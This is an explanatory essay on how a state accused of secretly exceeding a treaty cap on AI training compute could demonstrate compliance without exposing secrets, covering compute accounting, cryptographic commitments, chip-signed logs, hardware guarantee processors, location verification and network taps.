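# How a state accused of prohibited AI training could prove its innocence without revealing secrets

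## What an innocent state would have to prove

Training an artificial intelligence (AI) model means adjusting its weights, the numbers inside it, until its answers improve. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. Researchers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic steps, or floating-point operations (FLOP), it takes. Running a finished model to get answers is called inference. Inference uses the same chips, which is one reason an observer outside a data centre cannot easily tell what the machines inside are doing.

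Some proposed international agreements on AI would cap the number of operations in a single training run, because chips are easier to track than ideas. Sooner or later, one government will accuse another of secretly training a model above the cap. The accused state will deny it, and an international verification body will have to weigh the evidence. (Technical papers call the accused state the prover and the body the verifier.) The accused state must then show that its machines did not perform the prohibited training, though those machines may also hold some of its most valuable commercial and military secrets.

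### The limits in the MIRI draft

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) put such a cap in treaty language in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI is a research organisation that wants a long halt to the development of AI smarter than people at every mental task. Under the draft, no state could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Further training of an existing model, including any built before the agreement, would be limited to 10²³. The weights of many strong models are already public, so the drafters see no way to stop people from using them, but they think it feasible to stop large modifications.

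A state would need permission for smaller runs, down to 10²² operations. It would have to report each run before starting it, give the verification body supervised access to all the training code and data, and estimate the total number of operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then have to approve the run in writing. Runs below 10²² operations would be unrestricted.

These numbers are low by current standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so a state could not lawfully train it again. They also define a training run broadly, including fine-tuning (extra training for a particular purpose), reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and large searches over settings, as long as the process updates the model's weights. The drafters would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but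 they chose to limit operations because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before training it.

No agreement of this kind is in force, and none looks near. Scher and colleagues write that the political will does not yet exist. In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. That month, in *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) judged a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but saw a possible opening for narrower cooperation on the worst risks. When the two leaders met in Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted the technology to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). US Treasury secretary Scott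 Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He mentioned no limit on training. The leaders are due to meet again in mid-December.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a milder agreement between the United States and China, which would set no ceiling on training but would require each side to declare every run above a certain size and let the other monitor it. The aim would be to spare both governments an unpleasant surprise. An accused state would face much the same task as under the MIRI draft, since it would have to show that it had carried out no large undeclared runs.

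### What the state wants to keep secret

The weights, the finished product of the run, matter most because anyone who copies them can use the model without training anything. The training code contains the methods that let one developer get more out of the same chips than another. The data may include personal records, trade secrets or classified material. Some of the chips may be doing military work unrelated to AI, such as a physics simulation for a weapons laboratory, and a rival could learn something even from the dates and length of such a job.

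Even a state that released only its total operation counts would reveal sensitive information. AI companies usually keep the amount of computing behind their models secret for competitive reasons, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on a disclosure by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, conceded that publishing the company's figures came with a competitive disadvantage.

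The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman describe the general form of this problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. As Daley summarises it, a government has to see enough of a rival's activities to tell whether the rival is keeping its word, but what it sees may also reveal weak points it could exploit in a future conflict. Some agreements therefore fail even when both sides want the limits, because the accused state cannot safely give enough access to reassure the accuser.

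Under the MIRI draft, for example, each state would have to give the verification body a register of every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. The H100 is an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would list locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers, and the state would update it at least every 90 days. Without the register, nobody could check whether a state's account of its chips was complete, but it would also be very useful to anyone planning to bomb or sabotage the data centres. Scher and colleagues say one advantage of concentrating chips at declared sites is that other states could disable them more easily if their owner kept breaking the agreement.

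They also allow that facilities sensitive for national security might get more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors. This concession is reasonable and probably unavoidable, but it makes checks weakest at the sites where a government could most easily hide a forbidden training run.

There is no technical answer to how much access is enough. Daley recalls the talks on a nuclear test ban in early 1963, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections offered reassurance, but they also offered a chance to spy. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, rather than seismologists' estimates. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that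 year did not ban underground tests.

### A correct declaration and a complete one

An accused state would normally begin with a declaration, its own account of what its chips did. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, splits checking this account into two tasks. The verification body must establish that the declared uses complied with the rule, which means that the models and outputs were produced as the state described and have the properties the rule requires. It must also establish that there were no undeclared uses, either in data centres it knows about or in hidden ones, including large scattered collections of chips.

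A state would have to prove that its declaration is both correct and complete. Suppose it ran fifty-one jobs, the last of which was the forbidden run. If it describes the first fifty truthfully and omits the last, its declaration is correct but incomplete. If it lists all fifty-one but describes the last as a climate simulation, the declaration accounts for every hour of chip time but is false. Lifland (2026) makes the same distinction for companies in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, arguing that auditors must verify both that the computing they can see follows the claimed allocation and that there is none they can't see. Lifland's reason is that a company could cheat in either of these ways under almost any limit on AI development.

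Whether a state's account is correct depends partly on definitions, so a state with nothing to hide can still get it wrong. In reinforcement learning, for instance, a model produces many attempts at a task, and the developer uses the scored attempts to update the weights. Taken alone, producing the attempts is inference. The MIRI draft defines reinforcement learning as training, but its wording leaves room for argument over whether every attempt counts towards the total. A state that left the attempts out in good faith could be over the limit once the verification body added them.

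A state cannot rule out hidden sites by handing over records, because a log from one building doesn't show whether another exists. Scher and colleagues think data centres with more than 100,000 H100s are hard to hide, and that intelligence services can probably find those with around 10,000. They think it is unclear whether sites with 1,000 could be found, and that sites with fewer than 100 would be quite difficult to find. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s running at 40% of top speed would reach the training limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 29 days. One with 100 would need about 290 days, which is slow but feasible.

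To show that it has no secret data centres, the accused state depends on evidence that others hold: records of chip production and sales, foreign intelligence, and inspectors' findings. A true denial can fail to persuade, as Iraq's did before the 2003 war when it said it had no stockpiles of banned weapons. For known data centres, the state's own records can be much stronger evidence, if the verification body has grounds to believe them.

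### Records fixed before the accusation

A state's records are better evidence if it wrote them before the accusation. Once accused, the state knows which site, weeks and kind of job its accuser has in mind, and it can edit exactly those entries. Before the accusation, it would have had to guess which entries to edit.

A commitment is a cryptographic method of fixing a record early without showing it to anybody. The state takes a file, say one day's log from one data centre, adds a long random number to it, and puts the result through a hash function. This is a public formula that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, or fingerprint. Changing a single letter in the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same one. The state sends the fingerprint to the verification body that evening and keeps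 the file. Without the random number, the body could guess the log's contents by computing fingerprints for plausible logs and looking for a match.

If an accusation comes months later, the state hands over the file and the random number, and the body runs the formula itself to check whether the result matches the original fingerprint. To avoid revealing everything, the state can combine the fingerprints of thousands of separate records in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until a single fingerprint remains, and commit to that one. Later it can reveal one record, along with the few intermediate fingerprints that connect it to the final one, without revealing the other records.

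A commitment prevents a state from changing its log later, but the log may have been false from the start. Lying in advance is still harder than lying after an accusation, because the state has to invent the false log before knowing what other evidence the body will see. The log then has to stay consistent with whatever surfaces, such as electricity readings, the memories of staff or a model that turns up in use. Committing daily rather than yearly also leaves a forger hours instead of up to a year to make the log consistent. A state that expects false accusations therefore has good reason to start committing before anyone asks it to, since it cannot backdate a commitment.

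The MIRI draft has no such scheme. Its nearest equivalent is the duty to report code, data and estimated operations before starting a run of more than 10²² operations. This also fixes the record early, but it reveals much more because the inspectors see the contents.

### Adding up the chips' time

With the declared records fixed, the verification body can ask whether they add up to everything the chips could have done. This is compute accounting, and it rests on a simple identity:

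**capacity = declared work + idle time + unexplained remainder**

Capacity is the number of chips multiplied by each chip's top speed, the length of the period, and utilisation, which is the share of top speed that real work achieves. Utilisation is always well short of 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Idle time is counted as the work the chips would have done if they had not been switched off, broken or waiting for a job. An innocent state has to show that the remainder, which is whatever is left over, is too small to hold a forbidden run.

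Suppose a state has 20,000 chips in a declared data centre, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly that of an H100. Another state accuses it of prohibited training at some point in a 60-day period. At 40% utilisation, the cluster performs 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, or about 4.1 × 10²⁵ over the 60 days. A training run at the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations would use 2.4% of that capacity and take the full cluster about 35 hours.

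| Size of the undeclared run | Share of the 60-day capacity | Time on the full cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² (must be reported in advance) | 0.024% | 21 minutes |
| 10²³ (limit for further training) | 0.24% | 3.5 hours |
| 10²⁴ (limit for new models) | 2.4% | 35 hours |
| 3 × 10²⁴ (about the size of DeepSeek-V3) | 7.2% | 4.3 days |
| 10²⁵ | 24% | 14.5 days |
| 10²⁶ | 241% | 145 days |

The account therefore has to be accurate to within 2% or so, at the least, to exclude a run at the main limit. Suppose that its errors follow a bell curve, and that the verification body accepts a 5% chance of condemning an innocent state and a 5% chance of clearing one that carried out a run of exactly 10²⁴. The standard deviation of the error then has to be about 0.7% of capacity. For the lower limit on further training, it has to be about 0.07%, and it is hard to imagine anyone accounting for the use of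 20,000 chips that accurately.

A state accused of a large violation can clear itself with fairly rough figures, at least for its known data centres. The cluster could not have performed 10²⁶ operations in the time, and a run of 10²⁵ would leave nearly a quarter of its computing unaccounted for. The hard cases are alleged runs within a few multiples of the limit.

Shorter accounting periods help somewhat. Over two weeks the same cluster can perform 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, and a forbidden run completed in that time would use a tenth of this capacity. A state trying to hide the run would spread it over the full 60 days, using only 2.4% of capacity in each two-week period. The body might still detect the run by adding several periods together, because random errors shrink as a share of the total, but this would not reduce an error that is always in the same direction.

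### How accurate an audit might be

Nobody has yet audited a country's chips in this way. The closest equivalents are proposals for companies. Lifland defines a verified compute allocation disclosure as a record, verified by an outside auditor, of how a company divides its computing between purposes such as AI research, safety research and serving customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, is a small step towards this. It gives a snapshot of how the company allocates its computing and announces plans for outside evaluators to monitor such figures.

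*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes the records a company would keep. The company logs every job with its owner, the type and number of chips, the hours, and the code and data it used. For inference, it also records the model, the amount of text processed and, for most customers, the text itself. Staff and AI classifiers then sort the jobs by purpose, convert hours on different chips into a common unit, and estimate how much capacity stood idle. In the paper's made-up example of a disclosure, 64% of computing goes to research that makes models more capable, 19% goes to serving customers, and 7% is idle.

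Dean and Larsen consider the basic version too weak to withstand a company that wants to cheat. They think additional auditing measures could reduce the error to about 6%, even under significant adversarial pressure. If that figure is a share of all computing, then in the 60-day example it equals 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, two and a half times the forbidden run. Such an audit would only just detect a secret training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's, and it could not rule out a run at the limit.

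The comparison is loose. Part of the difficulty for Dean and Larsen is deciding which research makes models more capable. That question is vaguer than whether a job updated a model's weights, so a treaty body might do better. It might also do worse, because a government can put more pressure on its staff than a company can and has better reasons to keep auditors out. The 6% is an estimate of what auditors could achieve, and no one has tested it. I think it is the right order of magnitude, and that the MIRI limit requires greater accuracy.

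An honest state has to prove that the chips it calls idle did no work, because a cheat could hide a forbidden run by reporting the chips as spare or under repair. In the running example, the 7% idle share is enough for 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations, or nearly three forbidden runs. Power meters may help, because chips draw much less electricity when they are idle.

Dean and Larsen also suggest drawing, say, 30 projects at random, in proportion to the computing they used, and publishing descriptions of them. They would draw only from work that a company says does not make its models more capable. If a verification body instead drew 30 samples from the whole 60-day account, and a forbidden run were hidden in it under a false label, the chance that at least one sample landed on the run would be 52%. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 123 samples, and an expert would still have to recognise that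 the label was false. Sampling works only if the state locks its records before the draw, since otherwise it could rewrite whichever entry came up.

### How an honest state fails

Utilisation is the weakest number in the account. In the example, one percentage point of utilisation over 60 days amounts to 1.04 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly more than the forbidden run. If the state's jobs really ran at 40% and the verification body assumes 45%, the body will calculate a capacity of 4.7 × 10²⁵ operations and find about 5 × 10²⁴ missing. That would be enough for five illegal runs, although none took place. Scher and colleagues use 50% in one of their calculations and call it realistic but optimistic. If the body used that figure, it would find enough operations missing for ten illegal runs.

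The verifier also cannot simply accept the state's own utilisation figure, because a guilty state would understate its efficiency by a percentage point or two and hide the prohibited run in the difference. It cannot look up the right value either. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best utilisation a given job could reach on a given cluster as an open research problem. They treat duplicated operations as a separate complication. A job may repeat some of its arithmetic, for example to save memory or after a crash, which keeps the chips busy without adding to the declared result.

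Broken chips can produce the same false alarm. Under the MIRI draft, a defective chip counts as working until the verification body certifies its destruction. If about 480 of 20,000 chips were broken and awaiting certification, the missing capacity over 60 days would match a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP.

The state would also have to show which number format each job used. Chips can calculate with numbers stored in 16 bits or, less precisely, in 8, and an H100 does roughly twice as many operations a second in the 8-bit format. Scher and colleagues define the H100's speed by the 16-bit rate, but they want to count operations in whichever way gives the higher total, so an 8-bit operation counts in full. The state in the example would have twice the capacity if its chips had worked in 8 bits throughout. Unless it can show which formats it used, it can't rule out undeclared work as large as everything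 it declared.

Besides these mistakes within the audit, the accusation itself may rest on a mistake. Outsiders tend to estimate how much computing a new model took to train from what it can do, and they can be badly wrong. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, revealed on 4 December that most of the Claude models Anthropic released this year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. McCandlish said the same and attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms.

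As algorithms improve, estimates of the computation used to train a model become too high if they assume older methods. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the operations needed for a given level of ability fall by a factor of three every year. Suppose a state trains a model with 5 × 10²³ operations, half of what the draft allows, and has all the required approvals. A foreign analyst who assumes last year's training methods will estimate 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations and report a violation. The state could answer by showing how it trained the model, but that would reveal its efficient method, which it would least like a rival to see.

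The same disclosure has raised a more basic worry. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, calls it really bad news for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying computing, because clusters too small to monitor may already be enough to train dangerous models, or may soon be. Another user replied that Anthropic's statement covers only most of its models, so the strongest may have used more computing. The reply is fair but does little to remove the worry.

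As a result, an accused state would face tighter limits. If negotiators lowered the ceiling threefold each year to keep pace with the algorithms, it would be about 1.1 × 10²³ operations after two years. The cluster in the example could complete a run of that size in under four hours, so the state would have to account for its 60 days to within about a quarter of one per cent.

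## Logs signed by the chips themselves

An outside auditor has to estimate how heavily the chips were used, and in the 60-day example an error of one percentage point was enough to hide a forbidden run or falsely indicate one. If each chip recorded its own use and signed the record with a key that its owner could not copy, the accused state could provide a measurement instead of an estimate. Much of the technology already exists because people who rent computers want proof that nobody has tampered with the machines.

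### From the factory key to the log

The manufacturer stores a secret number, the private key, in a protected part of each chip and keeps a list of the matching public keys. Only the chip can sign with its private key, so anyone with the matching public key can check that a signature came from that chip.

When the chip starts up, a small program in its permanent memory runs first. It checks that the manufacturer has signed the next layer of software before letting it run. Each layer checks the one above it in the same way, up to the operating system, in a process called secure boot. Some chips also reject older versions of the software, so the owner cannot reinstall one with a known flaw.

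The verification body can then ask for an attestation. It sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip returns that number with the fingerprints of the software it has loaded, all signed with its private key. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old answer. The body compares the fingerprints with those of the software it has approved.

So far the body knows which system software is running but nothing about the jobs, so the approved software also has to keep a log. In the scheme that Baker and colleagues outline, the state declares with each job whether it is training or inference, and where in memory the weights and data are. The software checks the declaration against what the chips do and signs a certificate. How to do that check is still an unsolved problem. A cheat could disguise the weights of a forbidden model as harmless output, so the software has to follow what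 happens inside the cluster as well as what leaves it.

The software can make edits visible by including the fingerprint of each log entry in the next entry and keeping the latest fingerprint in the chip's protected memory. A counter that only goes up would expose a missing certificate. In the earlier example of fifty-one jobs, a state that handed over only fifty certificates would have to explain why the signed counter read fifty-one. Baker and colleagues also suggest chips that lose some of their functions unless the verification body confirms it has received the latest certificates.

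The log can stay in the data centre until there is an accusation. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) compares this to an aircraft's black box. In one version it describes, the system copies the chips' memory at random moments and stores only the copies' fingerprints in hardware. In an audit, the state would produce the full copies, along with the code and data that explain how each led to the next. The audit would reveal a great deal, but only about the period in question.

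### What today's chips support

With Confidential Computing, the hardware also encrypts the job's data, so the company that owns the machine cannot read it. A customer can ask for an attestation first and send the data only if it shows that the right software is running.

Two parties that distrust each other can use the same feature. Each supplies encrypted data, both examine the program before it processes the data, and the hardware releases only the result. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has piloted confidential safety tests this way with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. In principle, a verification body could examine a state's training records this way without taking a copy.

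Nvidia, Huawei, Google and the British chip designer Graphcore have built or announced versions of this technology. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, Nvidia's was an early release that worked within a single server but not across several. That limit matters because a forbidden run needs many servers. At 40% utilisation, one server with eight H100s would take about ten years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

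Progress since then has been limited. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI's account of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, describes current versions as generally impractical for large-scale training. One direction it lists for future research is evidence of how much computation a training run used.

Petrie and Aarne describe how two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, are already working on signed training records. Keys in the hardware sign a record of the software, and then of the code and data loaded for training. Such a record can show how a particular model was trained, but it can't rule out that others were trained too.

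### Receipts for every job

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware designed for disputes between states. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second, simpler processor, called the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, sensors would trigger a mechanism that erases the signing key. The design would be public so that each side's experts could look for hidden functions.

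For each piece of work, the guarantee processor would sign a receipt that records which data went in, how the chip processed it and what came out. The receipt can contain fingerprints in place of the data, along with the number of operations that each device contributed. If three groups of chips put 2 × 10²³, 3 × 10²³ and 10²³ operations into a model, the processors could combine their receipts into one for 6 × 10²³, and then turn that into a signed statement that the model took fewer than 10²⁴ operations. The verification body would need only that statement.

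Petrie and Aarne explain how the counting would work across many chips. Each chip restarts before a job, which clears its memory, and begins its count again from zero under a new session number. Whenever it sends data to another chip, it attaches a list of every chip that helped produce the data, with each one's count. The receiving chip merges this list with its own and keeps the higher count for any chip on both lists.

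The list has to record each chip's work separately. If chip A sends its results to B and C, and both pass theirs on to D, a single running total would count A's work twice. For a million chips, the list would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data the chips already exchange.

This method would settle whether the attempts made in reinforcement learning count towards the total, because it would count the operations behind them automatically. The receipts could also record each operation's number format, which would remove the doubt about 8-bit and 16-bit work.

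A cheating developer might try to reset the count by saving a half-trained model outside the system and bringing it back as ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that auditors inspect incoming data and vouch for its fingerprint, or that the system accept only data whose fingerprint was recorded months earlier. In their example, the cap is 10²⁶ operations and the delay is three months. A developer could still reach 10²⁷ by restarting from saved copies, but it would take ten restarts and at least 30 months.

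To show that no run exceeded the limit, the state would need receipts for all the work on all the chips. Petrie and colleagues would use compute accounting to check that no receipts are missing. The guarantee processors would also confirm which chips were idle or offline, so no one would have to rely on the state's own account.

### The 60-day accusation

Suppose all 20,000 chips in the running example had guarantee processors. The state would have to account for 28.8 million chip-hours over 60 days. It would present one signed statement that no result took more than 10²⁴ operations to produce, and another that receipts covered nearly all of those hours.

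To set a safe allowance for hours missing from the logs, the verification body would assume that the chips worked at top speed throughout any gap, using the faster 8-bit format. The allowance would then not depend on anyone's estimate of utilisation. At that speed, a run of 10²⁴ operations would need about 139,000 chip-hours, or 0.48% of the total. If the gaps added up to less than that, or about seven hours per chip, no forbidden run could fit into them. For the lower limit of 10²³ operations on further training, the allowance would be about 42 minutes per chip, which is strict but conceivable.

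An honest state could still appear to exceed the limit, because the tally includes all work that could have influenced a result, whether or not it did. If two unrelated jobs exchange data through the same chips, the second job's tally also includes the first job's work. The cluster performs about 41 times the limit in 60 days, so a few careless connections could push a lawful job's tally over it. To prevent this, the state would have to keep its jobs apart and restart the chips between them, which is unusual for a data centre and would take up some working time.

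What the verification body sees would depend on how far the dispute goes:

| What the state hands over | What the body learns | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Combined statements | No result exceeded the limit, and the receipts cover the chips' time | Weights, code, data, and the size and date of each job |
| Individual receipts | The size of each job, the chips it used and the fingerprints of its data | Weights, code and the data itself |
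| Memory copies with code and data | How a particular job ran, step by step | The contents of other jobs |

The first row would be enough if the processors could check the claim automatically. A cap on operations is well suited to automatic checking because it is a number. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a laboratory running physics simulations could similarly obtain a receipt showing that its chips did no AI work that month. But the software would need to reliably tell a simulation from training, even if the training was disguised, as the accuser suspects.

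Petrie and colleagues suggest that when an automatic check fails, a representative of the verification body could read the detailed receipts in a controlled room and leave with only what they remember. In future, an AI system might read the receipts instead, and the state could be surer that the reader passed on only its conclusion.

### Who made the chip

All of this depends on the first key. The chip's designer can normally sign its software updates too, and whoever generates the keys could keep copies and use them to sign false logs that look exactly like real ones.

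Suppose the United States accuses China of a forbidden training run on Nvidia chips. China would have to worry that Nvidia, under pressure from the US government, could forge incriminating records or send an update that leaks secrets. It may also fear that its chips will stop working, since one version of the flexible design disables any chip that misses a regular update. If the chips came from Huawei, the United States would have to worry that Huawei had helped the Chinese government sign false records of innocence.

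A clean log is more persuasive when it comes from chips designed in the accuser's country. Washington could hardly accuse Nvidia of forging evidence in China's favour, although it could still argue that China had tampered with the chips after buying them. But a government that expects to be accused has good reason to avoid depending on a rival's hardware, so it may be the least likely to have this evidence.

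In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) take such suspicions seriously, citing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately introduced subtle weaknesses into two American encryption standards. Publishing a design may not expose such subtle flaws, so Aarne and Petrie propose that experts from rival governments justify every design choice to each other or develop a new design together.

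If the governments could not work together even to that extent, each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor. All data would pass through both, and the chip would lock if their outputs differed. Neither side would have to trust the other's processor, and Aarne and Petrie think the extra cost might rise from 5% to 10% of the chip's price. However, one side could sabotage the other's chips by making its own processor give a different output. A design that recorded the mismatch and let the chip keep running would be easier to accept.

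For existing designs, Baker and colleagues suggest transferring the authority to approve software from the manufacturer to the verification body. Inspectors would also have to check that the physical chip matches its published design. They could strip a random sample of chips layer by layer and photograph each layer with an electron microscope, though this destroys the sampled chips.

Aarne and Petrie propose thorough tests on about one finished device in a thousand, which they calculate would give a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. The cheat in the running example would need only about 480 chips, working for the full 60 days, to complete a run of 10²⁴. Testing one chip in a thousand would have a 38% chance of including at least one of them. To raise that to 95%, inspectors would have to test about one chip in 160, or 125 of the state's 20,000. At $30,000 each,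 those 125 chips are worth under $4 million, in a cluster worth $600 million. Inspectors would have to take the sample from the data centre, since a test at the factory would miss any chip that the state altered later.

### How well the chips resist their owner

Confidential Computing mainly protects a customer from the company that owns the machine. In a treaty dispute, the accused state may be both customer and owner, and the verification body needs protection from false records. The state has the chips and can have a government laboratory spend months trying to tamper with them.

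Researchers have shown physical attacks that defeat this kind of protection. As of April 2025, Nvidia did not present its Confidential Computing as secure against sophisticated physical tampering, according to Petrie and Aarne. Intel reported that its own staff had found all 21 of the hardware vulnerabilities it discovered in 2024. Baker and colleagues find this less reassuring because security researchers told them that chip companies rarely invite leading outside laboratories to test their products.

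An accused state can use chips that could be broken into, as long as any break-in would be noticed. Seals, cameras and random inspections may be enough to show that hundreds of chips remained intact. Petrie and Aarne think older kinds of seal may not be perfectly secure, but would be hard to defeat undetected on a large share of a data centre's chips. If a bump or a power fault triggered a false alarm, however, and an honest state's chip erased its key, the chip could no longer sign records, and the verification body might suspect a break-in.

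*AViD Workshop 2026* concludes that attestations from hardware in an adversary's data centre are probably not enough on their own against a state. That seems right for current chips. A signed log would still make lying harder, because a cheating state would have to defeat the hardware as well as invent the records.

### Older chips

Most of the flexible design has not been built. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures power use, and they hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, which now looks unachievable. They estimated that building the full mechanism into new chips would take one to four years. Older chips would then remain useful for the most advanced AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers started today, the changeover would end between mid-2030 and late 2034.

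Even that estimate may be too optimistic for a limit as low as 10²⁴, because old chips that are useless for the largest models can still complete a run of this size. The verification body would have to watch old chips for longer than estimated, or have their owners replace them. Baker and colleagues put the cost of replacing 4 million H100s at $120 billion.

It would be quicker to replace the network card, which connects a server to the others. A new card could contain the guarantee processor and record the traffic between servers, although it would record less of what happens inside each chip. In a cluster with both old and new chips, a state could cheat by connecting an old chip that keeps no log to newer ones that do. Baker and colleagues suggest that the newer chips require a signed certificate from every chip they work with. An honest state with a mixed cluster would then have to separate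 its old machines and account for them in some other way.

### Location checks in 2026

The closest thing to a working system checks where chips are. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require non-US cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US Commerce Department. It covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, five times as many as in the running example. Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

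The tool uses data from the servers and the time messages take to arrive, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a trusted computer within a thousandth of a second must be less than 150 kilometres away. A slow answer does not show how far away the chip is, because the owner may have delayed it. Voltgrid News cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the location is accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. That is enough to place a chip near a declared site but not to show which building it is in.

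The US Congress may soon require a check like this on exported chips. The Chip Security Act would allow inspections, written assurances from companies or location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has called the requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them.

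In March 2026, a House committee passed a version of the bill that would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement (Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Congress is negotiating whether to include the bill in the annual defence act, whose final text is due this month.

These measures target smuggling, and none would record what a chip computes. They could still help an accused state show that its listed chips were at declared sites and had not gone to a secret one. If the manufacturer gave the verification body a list of every key it had issued, the body would also know how many chips should respond. The state would then have to account for any that did not, including those it had sold or scrapped. A chip that was made in secret, or that left the factory before such keys existed, would not be on the list, so the body would not notice if it failed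 to respond.

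## Measurements taken outside the chips

If neither side trusts the chips, or the chips are too old to keep signed logs, the accused state can offer readings from separate devices. The devices are attached to the network cables or the power supply, and they do not rely on anything the chips report about themselves.

Rival governments can check a device that only copies or measures a signal more easily than an AI chip, which inspectors have to destroy to examine fully. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, points out that such a device does not need the most advanced manufacturing. Its makers could use older methods, which leave circuits large enough to photograph, or two rivals could build it together.

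Harack and colleagues think engineers might, with focused effort, design, build and install such devices in as little as several months, far sooner than new chips could replace the old ones. But they see many unanswered questions about the cost, difficulty and time involved in installing the devices at scale. Overall, they judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort.

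### Recording the network traffic

A network tap copies everything that passes along a cable. Stock exchanges already use taps to keep evidence for regulators, and Deutsche Börse has 60 of them in Frankfurt. Cankaya's 2026 MIRI working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes putting taps on every cable that connects a group of AI servers to the outside world.

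When a customer sends a question to a model, the question and the answer both travel over a tapped cable. The tap computes a fingerprint of each batch of traffic and sends the verification body only the fingerprint. It does not identify whether a batch contains a question, part of a file or an engineer's command. The state keeps its own copy of the traffic and a list of which fingerprints belong to which job. Months later, the body can pick some fingerprints at random, and the state must produce the matching traffic. That traffic then goes into a trusted cluster, a small isolated group of computers that both sides have checked, which can re-run the declared job.

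A tap's fingerprints are stronger evidence than daily commitments to a log that the state writes itself, because the tap computes them directly from the traffic. The state therefore can't lie about what a batch contained, although it can still lie about what the batch was for.

Cankaya separates recording from evaluation so that the tap can be very simple, with no software to attack. The programs that evaluate the traffic run elsewhere. The body can improve them later and apply them to old records, so a cheat would have to guess what future programs will detect.

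The state still has to worry about a foreign device inside its data centre. Cankaya's solution uses optical splitters. The simplest is two fused glass fibres that divide the light between two cables. It has no circuits, and an inspector can check it with a microscope. A splitter on the tap's outgoing cable gives the state the same signal that the body receives. The state recomputes the fingerprints from its own copy of the traffic and checks that the tap sent nothing else. The state can also pass the signal through its own relay, in case the tap hides a message in the timing or colour of the light. A second splitter lets the body check that the relay has not altered the fingerprints.

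Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) give a detailed design for such a device in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. They think that a small team could build a demonstration model in a few months, and that the approach would work for data centres with more than 100,000 chips. They have not yet tested it in hardware. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,600 times as much. Other researchers have processed traffic at that higher speed for a related purpose, using a programmable network switch.

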